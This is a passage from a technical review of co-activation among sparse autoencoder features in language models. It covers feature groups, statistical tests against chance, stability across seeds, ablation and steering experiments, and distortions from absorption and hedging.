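Clarke and colleagues suggest that the features together may measure position. Four features in a row, each overlapping only with its neighbours, can produce seven on/off patterns (one alone, then that one with the next, and so on). The plotted strings have eleven positions, 0 to 10, so the group could identify each one only if the activation strengths also carry information. The researchers proposed training a classifier to recover the position from the five activations and comparing it with one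 that uses the model's full activations, but had not done so.

This group looks a lot like the year features that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Clarke and colleagues point out that a wider SAE might give every position its own feature. If so, the group would provide little evidence about how the model itself counts characters.

### The senses of "how"

Another five-feature group at the same layer fires mostly on the word "how". The corners of its map correspond to three uses: degree ("how difficult this issue is"), manner ("how doctors can ethically use") and questions ("How did you guys meet?"). Two of the features fire together on the manner use. Between the corners, the activation is split mainly between the features for the uses on either side, and the texts are harder to classify. For example, "how I train you" could be part of a question or a statement.

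Clarke and colleagues suggest that the split might represent the model's uncertainty about the meaning, and that co-firing could then serve as a measure of it. Separate features for separate senses are plausible. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), the strongest feature for the word "space" in one context promotes tokens such as "flight" and "gravity", while the strongest in another promotes "Layout". But many features don't separate senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that between 18% and 32% of the active features in each layer's GPT-2 SAE respond alike to different senses of a word, and that an SAE four times as wide gives nearly the same figures. Such features would fire alongside the sense features on both clear and ambiguous text, so co-firing is evidence of ambiguity only if it increases when the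 text is ambiguous, as it seems to do for "how".

The same co-firing pattern can have different causes. Two SAE features both fire when the activation vector lies between their directions. The vector could be there because the model hasn't resolved the meaning, because both meanings apply (as in a pun), or because the text has a definite meaning halfway between the two. "Most of" has a definite intermediate meaning, for example, but its features trade off in the same way as those for "how". The activations alone don't distinguish composition from ambiguity in these cases, so the distinction depends on the researcher's reading of the text. A more direct test would be to check whether the model's next-word predictions also become less certain in the mixed cases.

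The shape of the graph might also help. A modifier that applies to many words should produce a hub, while overlapping senses should produce links between nearly all pairs. The web-address group is already an exception, since its features seem to work together without a hub.

A similar group in Gemma-2-2b, which fires on possessive apostrophes, is easy to misinterpret. Clarke and colleagues interpret its three corners as possession by objects, by specific people or groups, and by generic people such as "the sellers". All eight of their examples for generic people have a bare apostrophe after an "s", including the surnames Jones and Majors. All eight of their examples for specific people have "'s", including "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals". Spelling explains these two corners at least as well as the kind of possessor does. The object corner contains both spellings, so spelling can't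 explain the whole group.

### Combined meanings, divided concepts or a coarse dictionary

Features in a group may jointly express something that none of them has a label for. The amounts group and the day hub both support this, since the hub's role is invisible when it is read alone. However, each mixture in the amounts group means roughly what one would guess from the members' labels, so reading the members separately would not be very misleading. Mixtures may not be this predictable in general. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, meanings added up neatly in a toy model with synthetic inputs but apparently not in natural text.

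The features in a group may also divide up one concept that has several dimensions, as the day features seem to. Such a set shows up in a graph of positive links only if a hub connects its members, as one did for the days. There may be many similar sets without a hub, and Clarke and colleagues' method would have left their features isolated. The method works better for the other arrangement that Bhalla and colleagues describe, in which a small fixed set of features spans the whole concept and fires together.

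The least interesting explanation for the groups is that the SAE has too few features, and the results on width and on the sparser layer-12 SAE point to this. One reason to doubt it is that the sparsity penalty can lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of the separate concepts behind them, as *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* argues. Clarke and colleagues were therefore surprised to find separate features for parts of a combination. But a narrow SAE has too few features to represent every combination, so the separate features could be a result of its size, in which case they wouldn't show whether the model keeps the parts separate.

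The cases do not show how common such patterns are, because the researchers chose them by hand, and a search through enough maps will turn up some clear ones. In Gemma-2-2b, they looked through PCA maps of groups with five to seven features for ones that made sense, and they found Gemma's groups generally less interpretable than GPT-2's. They do not report what share of the groups had a clear interpretation.

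In the October 2024 abstract, Clarke wrote that only some of the groups can be understood by reading their features independently, but by December the team's view was that features "remain largely independently interpretable" within the groups. The later view rests on the fuller write-up and fits the cases better, since the day features, the amount features and the "how" features all have sensible labels on their own. The clear exceptions are the hub features and a group for "first", "second" and "third" in Gemma-2-2b, where three features all respond strongly to "first" and differ only in their relative strengths on other ordinals.

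### Larger models

None of the later studies on larger models repeats the comparison from 768 to 49,152 features, so nobody knows whether the decline with width continues in larger models. Some of these studies find similar groups by other methods. Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model, which can use negative links as well as positive ones, on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias that they had already identified with labelled data, and a new one that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They still call this kind of search a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the co-firing signal less clear.

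Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features across layers, mainly in Gemma 2 2B with some results for Gemma 2 9B. For each prompt, such as a question about the capital of China, they took the five strongest features on every token and linked features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text and kept the connected components. Some components corresponded to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as "capital city". Concept components usually began in the first layer, and relation features were concentrated in later layers.

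Automatic descriptions of single features were a poor guide to what the components represented. No component from the prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain. The component for China was identical whether the prompt asked about its capital or its currency, but correlation within one prompt is a very weak test of whether features belong together. If the word "China" occurs once, any two features that fire only on that word have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. A concept component may therefore be little more than the rare features that respond to one token across layers.

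## Testing a group against chance, new data and intervention

Most clustering methods return groups whether or not the data contain any, so a group needs testing before anyone relies on it. Comparing it with groups found in shuffled data shows whether chance could have produced it. A harder test is to repeat the grouping on new text or with a retrained SAE, which shows whether the group is reproducible. The hardest test is to switch the group's features off, or turn them up, and check whether the model's output changes as the group's label predicts.

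### Chance among 134 million pairs

An SAE with 16,384 features has 134,209,536 feature pairs. The p-value for a pair is the probability that the two features would fire together at least as often as observed if they were independent. Even if every pair were independent, about 1.3 million pairs would have a p-value below 0.01.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate a researcher will accept by the number of pairs. With 5%, the cutoff is $0.05/134{,}209{,}536 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-10}$, and the probability of letting even one false pair through is at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first $k$ pairs, where $k$ is the largest rank that satisfies

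$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

On average, at most a share $q$ of the kept pairs is then false. With $q$ = 1%, a pair with a p-value of 0.00003 survives if at least 402,629 pairs have p-values that low, since chance alone would supply only about 4,026. (The guarantee assumes independent tests or a mild form of dependence. Pairs that share a feature are not independent, so the 1% is approximate.)

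Neither correction measures how strongly two features are associated. In a sample of a million tokens, two features that each fire on 10,000 tokens and share 170, against 100 expected by chance, pass the Bonferroni cutoff with a phi of 0.007. Two features that each fire on 10 tokens and share 2 fail it with a phi of 0.2. A significance test therefore can't replace a threshold on the score. Similarly, Li and colleagues' result of 954 standard deviations did not show that lobes and decoder directions agree closely.

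### Shuffles that keep the structure of text

These p-values assume that every token is an independent draw, but a feature's firings often aren't independent. A feature for French fires on one French token after another, so its firings come in runs. Suppose two unrelated features each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens, always in runs of ten. The expected overlap is one token, the same as for scattered firings, but two runs that overlap usually share several tokens. The chance of sharing eight or more is about 5%, compared with about 1 in 100,000 for scattered firings. Across 134 million such pairs, that is about 7 million false positives, while the independence formula predicts about 1,400.

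Shuffling each feature's record token by token has the same flaw, because it breaks up the runs. A better shuffle keeps them and destroys only the alignment between features. Rotation does this by moving a feature's whole record along the corpus by a random distance, different for each feature, and wrapping the end around to the start. What a shuffle keeps determines which explanations it can rule out:

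| Shuffle, done separately for each feature | What it keeps | What cannot explain co-firing above the shuffled level |
|---|---|---|
| reorder all tokens | firing rate | firing rates |
| rotate the record | firing rate, runs | runs |
| reorder whole blocks of text | firing rate, runs inside a block, position in the block | position effects, such as firing on the first token |
| reorder blocks within each source | all of these, and the firing rate in each source | the mix of sources in the corpus |
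| reorder among occurrences of the same token | firing rate on each token type | a shared token driver |

A group that passes the test in the first row but fails the one in the fourth may just be a set of features that are all common on StackExchange. This matters little if the group is labeled "programming help", but anyone who labels it "debugging" has to explain why it disappears without StackExchange data.

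With $N$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(N+1)$, so reaching $3.7 \times 10^{-10}$ for each pair would take about 2.7 billion shuffles. The usual solution is to record only the highest score in each shuffled table. If a real pair scores above the maximum of all 99 shuffles, its p-value is 0.01, corrected for testing every pair. For 16,384 features and two million tokens, counting the 99 shuffled tables takes under two hours. Rare features distort the maximum, because two features that each fire once have a phi of 1 if a shuffle puts them on the same token. Requiring a minimum firing count prevents this, as does recording a separate maximum for each band of firing rates.

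Testing pairs doesn't test groups, however, so the whole procedure, including the threshold and the clustering, has to run on the shuffled data too. If it returns 40 groups from the real data and 35 of similar size from the shuffled data, the 40 are poor evidence of structure, even if every edge inside them is significant.

### Scoring agreement between two groupings

The next step is to group the same features again on text that played no part in the first grouping, and to score how well the two results agree. Counting the pairs of features that both groupings treat alike (together in both or apart in both) gives the Rand index, which is high even for unrelated groupings. The adjusted Rand index subtracts the agreement expected by chance. With $n_{uv}$ as the number of features in group $u$ of the first grouping and group $v$ of the second, $a_u$ and $b_v$ as the group sizes, and $n$ as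 the number of features, it is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E}, \qquad S=\sum_{u,v}\binom{n_{uv}}{2},\quad A=\sum_u\binom{a_u}{2},\quad B=\sum_v\binom{b_v}{2},\quad E=\frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Take the seven cooking features, with heat grouped with baking in one run and with frying in the other. Then $S = 6$, $A = B = 9$ and $E = 81/21 \approx 3.86$, so the index is 0.42, while the unadjusted Rand index is 0.71. Adjusted mutual information uses the same correction on the mutual information $I$ between the two sets of labels:

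$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac12(H_1+H_2)-\mathbb{E}[I]}$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two sets of labels. For the cooking features, the score is 0.45. When one feature out of seven changes groups, either score falls by more than half, so small groups can have a stable core even when their score is modest. The adjusted Rand index counts pairs, so the largest groups dominate it. They affect adjusted mutual information less.

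Ungrouped features can inflate the adjusted Rand index between two runs if the program treats them as one large group. Suppose the same 900 of 1,000 features are ungrouped in both runs, and the other 100 fall into ten groups of ten that are unrelated between runs. The index is 0.99 when the ungrouped features count as a group, but about zero when computed on the 100 grouped features alone. Reporting the second figure, along with the number of features grouped in both runs, avoids the problem.

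When new text isn't available, resampling the original corpus can substitute for it. The program draws documents at random with replacement until it has a corpus of the original size, regroups the features, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. It has to draw whole documents rather than individual tokens, because tokens from the same document aren't independent. The share of resamples in which two features land in the same group shows which parts of a group are stable. Resampling can't reveal a quirk of the whole corpus, such as a template that appears in most documents.

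### Retraining the autoencoder

Everything so far keeps the SAE fixed. Retraining it from another random seed, which sets its starting weights, can change the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. In an SAE with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in one with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

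Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fires, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the second SAE was only 0.10.

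Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They score two SAEs with decoder directions $a_i$ and $b_j$ by the average cosine under the best one-to-one matching $M$ of their $n$ features:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac1n \max_M \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

TopK SAEs on language-model activations reached an average cosine of about 0.80. This isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42% figures, which are shares of features above a cutoff. If 60% of features had a match at 0.98 and the rest at 0.53, for example, the average would be 0.80. Song and Muhamed's team favours TopK, while Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty more consistent.

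Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from training length. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the overlap between seeds rose with the number of training activations, so a match rate depends partly on the training budget.

| Study | SAE | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | about 32,000 features, Pythia 160M | same partner, encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% of features |
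| Paulo and Belrose | about 131,000 features, Llama 3 8B | same | 30% of features |
| Song and colleagues | TopK, language-model activations | no cutoff, average cosine | 0.80 |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | 16,384 features, GPT-2 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% chance of reappearing, on average |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 16,384 features, 200 million training activations | decoder cosine above 0.9 | 19.8% of features |

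If each feature in a group of five reappeared independently 42% of the time, all five would reappear in 1.3% of retrained SAEs. Members of a group are unlikely to be independent, though, and there is some reason to think that groups survive retraining better than single features. The 75% in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, from 96 retrained SAEs, is an average over many features that reappear nearly every time and a smaller set that almost never do. That smaller set still spans nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace in each SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that often fewer than half of features persist across seeds, but that broader semantic clusters may be more consistent.

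A researcher can test this without matching any features. They label each block of text with its most active group, first using one SAE's groups and then the other's, and compare the two sets of labels using adjusted mutual information. The labels could agree even if the SAEs share few features.

Matched features may also do different things in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effect of removing a feature on the output of DINOv2, a vision model, with the effect of removing its match from another seed. The share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting that share beside the share of pairs with a high decoder cosine.

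### Small changes of wording

A group can also be unstable within a single SAE. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak recorded which features fired on a noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel", then inserted up to five adjectives, one at a time. Across 200 of these sequences, typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features stopped firing, and the share grew with each adjective. If features combined additively, the features for "shovel" would keep firing on "yellow shovel" and some for "yellow" would join them. The loss of features was broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

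The team doubts that absorption is the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar losses. They also judge interference between overlapping directions too weak to explain the effect's size. Among lost features that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had an input near zero at the noun, so they had faded rather than been strongly suppressed. Some of the loss may be legitimate. A feature that fires on nouns directly after "a" should stop firing when an adjective comes between them, even though the noun's meaning hasn't changed. A TopK SAE can't pass this test, because any newly active feature replaces an old one.

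How well a group's label survives rewording depends on what counts as the group being active. If each of five members independently has a 40% chance of dropping out when a text is reworded, a label that requires all five to fire would hold on only 8% of rewordings, while one that requires at least one to fire would hold on 99%. A useful test includes some edits that keep the group's label true and others that make it false. The group should keep firing only after the first kind.

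### Switching groups off and turning them up

None of these tests shows that the model uses a group. Deng and colleagues intervened on their groups in a paper that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. Each of these groups, or components, is a set of features from successive layers of Gemma 2 2B whose activations rise and fall together within one prompt. A 2025 version of the paper, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covers only countries.

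The three tasks were naming the capital, currency and language of 10 countries, translating 11 English words into three languages, and applying five transformations, such as the past tense, to 8 verbs. Together they cover 103 combinations of a concept and a relation. Each prompt for collecting activations gave three solved examples before the question, and the model answered every question correctly.

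To find which components mattered, the team set each component's features to zero and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Usually two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest. When asked for the capital of China, the model normally gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After the team set the country component's features to zero, the model's top answers were capitals of other countries, with Madrid at 39%, Warsaw at 10% and Rome at 9.5%.

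The researchers chose the components partly by judgment. For each country, they picked the components whose ablation changed the answers in the most sensible way, and kept the features that recurred across that country's prompts. For the other tasks, they merged several components that seemed relevant.

To steer the model, they ablated the component that matched the prompt and raised the features of another component to a fixed share of their highest recorded activation. The questions used a new format without solved examples. A trial succeeded if the model gave the answer that matched the amplified component.

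| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| verb transformations | 48% | 23% | 19% |

When asked about China's currency with Nigeria and capital cities amplified, the model gave "Abuja" a probability of 70%. For countries, the rate for changing both country and relation is about what two independent interventions would give (0.96 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89). On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the three country figures were 93%, 97% and 92%. The method mostly failed for synonyms, antonyms and past tenses, where relation steering never worked.

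The success rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried 20 steering strengths and used these same rates to choose which strength to report. Concept steering for countries worked 96% of the time at a strength of 0.10, but 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25. Relation steering was less sensitive to strength and stayed above 90% from 0.40 to 0.50. Some trials may also succeed even if steering changes nothing. France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and the answer key lists English for Nigeria, the UK and the US, so in 12 of the 270 concept trials the original answer already counts as the new one.

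The team also checked for side effects. With country components ablated, accuracy was 100% on other country facts and on verbs, and 93% on translation. Ablating verb components lowered accuracy more, to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions. A component that affects other tasks this much is a poor candidate for a module that handles one verb.

The baseline, the single feature whose ablation had the largest effect, achieved 83%, 83% and 75% on the country task, against 96%, 93% and 90% for whole components. This supports the claim that a concept is spread over several features. It doesn't show that co-activation is a good way to find them, because components could do better simply by having more features. The main results don't compare components with other feature sets of equal size. Random features would be a weak comparison, as they are unlikely to make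 a model answer "Abuja" to a question about China. A fairer comparison would use an equal number of features that fire on "Nigeria" but have no edge to the component. If those steered the model just as well, the correlation graph would have added nothing beyond the list of features that respond to the country's name.

### Neurons that fire together and neurons that act together

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran a similar search without any SAE, on the individual neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each neuron by how much it influenced the prediction, not by how strongly it fired. For the model's most likely next token $\hat y$ and a neuron with activation $h$ at the last position of the prompt, the score is

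$$a = \left| h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h} \right|$$

They kept the top five neurons in each layer for about 10 million prompts and linked neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than their separate frequencies predict. An edge needed at least five shared prompts and a z-score of at least 8, but z-scores mislead for small counts. If chance predicts 0.33 shared prompts, five shared prompts give a z-score of about 8, yet occur by chance about once in 40,000 pairs. With some 92 billion pairs of neurons, many such edges could be accidents. The next step guards against them. The team ran Leiden with the constant Potts model at resolutions from 32 to 1,024, which requires the average edge weight inside a group to exceed the resolution.

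They tested each group of up to 128 neurons on another 10 million prompts, intervening only in layers that contain some of its members:

- Removing the group must change the prediction (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- Keeping the group while removing the other neurons in those layers must preserve the prediction (at most 0.2).
- Removing the neurons of those layers altogether must change the prediction (at least 0.7), since otherwise preserving it would prove little.

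Seventeen "always on" neurons, which ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, stayed on during the last two interventions. By these criteria, groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. In one group, six neurons in six layers promote, after the word "an", words that begin with a vowel. Removing these six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, whereas keeping only them and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave 0.053.

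As a control, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping every group's size and layers and every neuron's frequency. In an experiment with one million prompts, the real groups covered 9.94% of the test prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. Groups rebuilt from activation strength alone, ignoring influence on the output, covered between 2.53% and 2.74%, no better than the shuffled ones.

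Among these neurons, firing strongly together barely predicted acting together. The result may not carry over fully to SAE features, because they fire far more rarely than neurons and so the fact that one fires is more informative. But SAE features can still fire together without acting together, because a model can compute two features from the same words and use only one of them for its next prediction. Two features can also act together without firing together, for example if one fires on "an" and the other on the token before it.

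Ablating features one at a time can also make every member of a group look unimportant when the group as a whole matters. With only the six neurons of the "an" group left in the group's six layers, removing any single neuron left the KL divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as removing none. Removing a particular two together raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20.

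### The control that an ablation needs

Removing 20 features usually changes a model's output more than removing one, and removing frequent features changes it more than removing rare ones. An ablation effect therefore means little unless it exceeds the effect of removing random groups with the same size, layers and firing rates. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* accounts for firing rate when it compares features that reappear across seeds with ones that don't. The stable features fire on 0.44% of tokens and the unstable ones on 0.18%, so the paper masks four unstable features for each stable one. The stable features still mattered much more for reconstruction and next-token prediction.

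The random features used as a control have to be drawn from those that fire on the same prompts as the group, with a similar total activation. Random features matched only on firing rate in general text will mostly be inactive on those prompts. Twenty features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens would together fire 0.2 times on average on a ten-token prompt, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing, so any real group would beat that control. Testing the 814 groups in Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues' study also requires a correction for the number of groups. A Bonferroni cutoff would be about 0.00006, which takes more than 16,000 random groups for each real one, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the practical choice.

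Steering offers a sharper test of whether co-firing features work as a unit. A researcher would turn up two features separately and then together, and compute how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate ones:

$$\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the log-probability of a chosen word. The comparison group would be pairs that rarely fire together but have the same firing rates and the same separate effects. If co-firing pairs depart from the sum of their separate effects no more than the comparison pairs do, their co-activation reflects the text they appear in, and there is no sign that the model combines them. Deng and colleagues steered a country and a relation together, which is close to this design, but they had no comparison pairs of this kind.

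## How the autoencoder's own errors distort co-activation

A firing record describes the SAE's features, but a researcher usually wants to know about the concepts behind them. Features would have the same correlations as their concepts if each feature fired exactly where its concept appears. In trained SAEs, features often don't do this, and two closely linked concepts can end up with features that never fire together. Counting over more text doesn't help, because the error comes from training, not the sample.

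### How absorption turns a phi of 0.40 into −0.11

Suppose a parent concept, such as "starts with S", is present on 25% of inputs, and a child concept, such as "the word *short*", on 5%. The child appears only where the parent does, so both are present on 5% of inputs:

$$\phi = \frac{0.05 - 0.25 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}} = \frac{0.0375}{0.0944} \approx 0.40$$

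In full absorption, the child's feature takes over the parent's direction, and the parent's feature stays silent wherever the child's feature fires. The parent's feature then fires on 20% of inputs, the child's still fires on 5%, and they share none:

$$\phi = \frac{0 - 0.20 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}} = \frac{-0.01}{0.0872} \approx -0.11$$

A graph of positive links would have no edge between them. With rarer concepts, even the negative value all but disappears.

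Training favours absorption because it lowers the sparsity penalty at no cost in reconstruction. In a proof by Chanin and colleagues, the parent and child concepts have perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1, and $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

$$w_{\text{parent}} = u - \delta v, \quad w_{\text{child}} = v, \quad d_{\text{parent}} = u, \quad d_{\text{child}} = v + \delta u$$

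When both concepts are present, the activation is $u + v$. The parent's feature takes the value $1-\delta$ and the child's takes 1, and the decoder returns $(1-\delta)u + v + \delta u = u + v$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The average penalty is $0.05(2-\delta) + 0.20$ times $\lambda$, so it falls from $0.30\lambda$ to $0.25\lambda$ as $\delta$ rises. (The proof ignores the growing length of $d_{\text{child}}$. If the penalty includes decoder length, full absorption costs $0.27\lambda$, which is still less than $0.30\lambda$.)

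Chanin and colleagues also trained a four-feature SAE on four artificial concepts with these firing rates. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When the child appeared only with the parent, the SAE learned the absorbed version of that pair but still recovered the other two concepts.

Two theoretical papers suggest that better training won't remove the problem. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts create solutions with absorption, where training can get stuck. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that separate features for a parent and child are unstable unless their directions align perfectly. Absorption makes the two features mutually exclusive, which is stable and also causes the negative phi.

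### Partial absorption and the firing cutoff

Absorption is often incomplete. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's feature still fired alongside the child's, but at 0.22 instead of 1. It stopped firing when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When they let the child appear without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 alongside the child's.

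The next table applies these strengths to the 25% and 5% example, with the child always accompanied by the parent.

| Parent feature's strength when the child fires | Phi, cutoff 0 | Phi, cutoff 0.5 | Pearson correlation of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no absorption) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.22 | 0.40 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0 (full absorption) | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

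In the third row, three reasonable analyses of the same SAE give a clear link, a negative link and no link. A cutoff of zero works best here, although it also lets in the most noise. If phi drops sharply as the cutoff rises, there is reason to suspect partial absorption.

### "Starts with S", but not "short"

In a Gemma-2-2b SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seems to detect words starting with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for variants of that word fires instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction from a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations), about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

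The model also uses that contribution. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers deleted the probe's direction from the feature before removing the feature.

To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly while every main feature for the letter was inactive. They counted absorption only if one other feature aligned with the probe and had a much larger effect than the rest. The rate rose with the SAE's width and sparsity. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs for other models. The measure misses partial absorption and absorption by several features at once, so the true rate is probably higher. It also covers only spelling, so the rate may differ for concepts such as "legal text".

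Because absorption increases with SAE width, it could be part of why groups shrink in wider SAEs, rather than features becoming more independent. Parent–child trees are especially vulnerable to absorption. O'Neill and colleagues' feature families rely on the share of a child's firings on which the parent also fires, and full absorption takes that share from 1 to 0.

### Lost children and invented combinations

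*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for nearly the opposite error, in which a shared "fruit" feature replaces separate features for apple, banana and pear. With $k$ children active and each child's own part having size $\alpha$, the shared feature becomes the cheaper code when the sparsity weight exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The formula follows if each active feature adds a penalty of $\lambda$ and each lost child adds $\alpha^2$ to the error. The total is then $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ for the shared feature and $\lambda k$ for separate features. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the shared feature has the lower total when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5 for two active children, or about 0.31 for five. In Chanin and colleagues' version, the graph contains both features without an edge between them, whereas here it contains no child features to link.

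SAEs can also learn features for combinations of concepts, such as the "red triangle" feature that *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, and this distorts co-activation. In an experiment in *Broken Latents*, an SAE with eight features was trained on four independent concepts, each present on 20% of inputs, and learned an extra feature for two of the concepts together. When both were present, only the combined feature fired. The two concepts' own features therefore each fired on 16% of inputs and never together, which gives a phi of −0.19 even though the true correlation between the concepts is zero.

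### The number words without "one"

In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found a group of features that fires on the number words "two" to "ten" but not on "one". To check whether their clustering had missed a member, they trained a linear probe to detect the words from "one" to "ten" and ranked the SAE's features by cosine similarity with the probe's direction. Members of the group were in the top ten, but a feature that responds most strongly to "one" ranked above all of them. That feature hardly ever fired with the other number features, so the clustering had correctly left it out.

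Clarke and colleagues suggest this may be related to absorption. If so, the "one" feature would carry the shared "number word" direction itself, while the features that represent that direction for the other numbers don't fire. The high cosine is consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it by removing the feature.

There are other possible explanations. "One" often isn't a number, as in "no one", so its feature may fire alongside different features. "May" also has other meanings, and its feature was missing from the GPT-2 Small months group. And if "one" supplied most of the probe's training examples, the probe's direction would be biased towards that word. Repeating the test used on "short", this time removing the "one" feature with and without the probe's direction, would help to decide between these explanations.

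### Hedging: concepts without a feature of their own

Absorption requires an SAE with room for both concepts. If the SAE has room for only one, the result is hedging, in which the feature for that concept also contains part of the other, correlated concept. Hedging occurs because representing two concepts imperfectly can give a lower reconstruction error than representing one perfectly.

The team behind *Feature Hedging* showed this with an SAE that has a single feature, using the same parent on 25% of inputs and child on 5%. If the feature's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the parent's, and encoder and decoder are the same, the lowest error comes from maximising the squared length it captures:

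$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

The maximum is at $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, or about 13°, where the child's share of the direction is 0.24 times the parent's. In the trained SAE, this ratio was about a quarter. A higher sparsity penalty didn't help, because the child's component never makes the feature fire on additional inputs.

The outcome was different for concepts that correlate without forming a hierarchy. When the correlation was positive, a weak sparsity penalty led to hedging and a strong one prevented it. With a negative correlation, the feature picked up a negative component of the missing concept regardless of the sparsity penalty. SAEs with a feature for each concept learned both kinds of pair correctly.

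In each of these cases the missing concept has no node in the co-activation graph, so its links can't appear at any threshold. One real example is an SAE with 8,192 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. When the team added one feature and continued training, the new feature came to fire on HTML code that loads style sheets. The existing feature that lost the largest component along the new direction responds to "rel", an attribute used mainly in such code. Before the addition, the graph could have shown the "rel" feature but not its link to style sheets.

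The team added 64 features to each SAE and gave the original SAE the same extra training. They measured hedging by how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones, compared with their shift along random directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer and fell as width grew, but stayed above zero at 65,536. Making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption therefore makes hedging worse.

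The team's proposed remedy, the balance matryoshka SAE, uses absorption and hedging to offset each other. A matryoshka SAE has nested levels, and each inner level must reconstruct the activation without the features outside it. A parent in an inner level can't stop firing on its children's inputs without damaging that reconstruction. But the inner level is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption adds a negative one, so the team gave the inner levels an adjustable weight to balance the two. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 nearly cancelled both errors.

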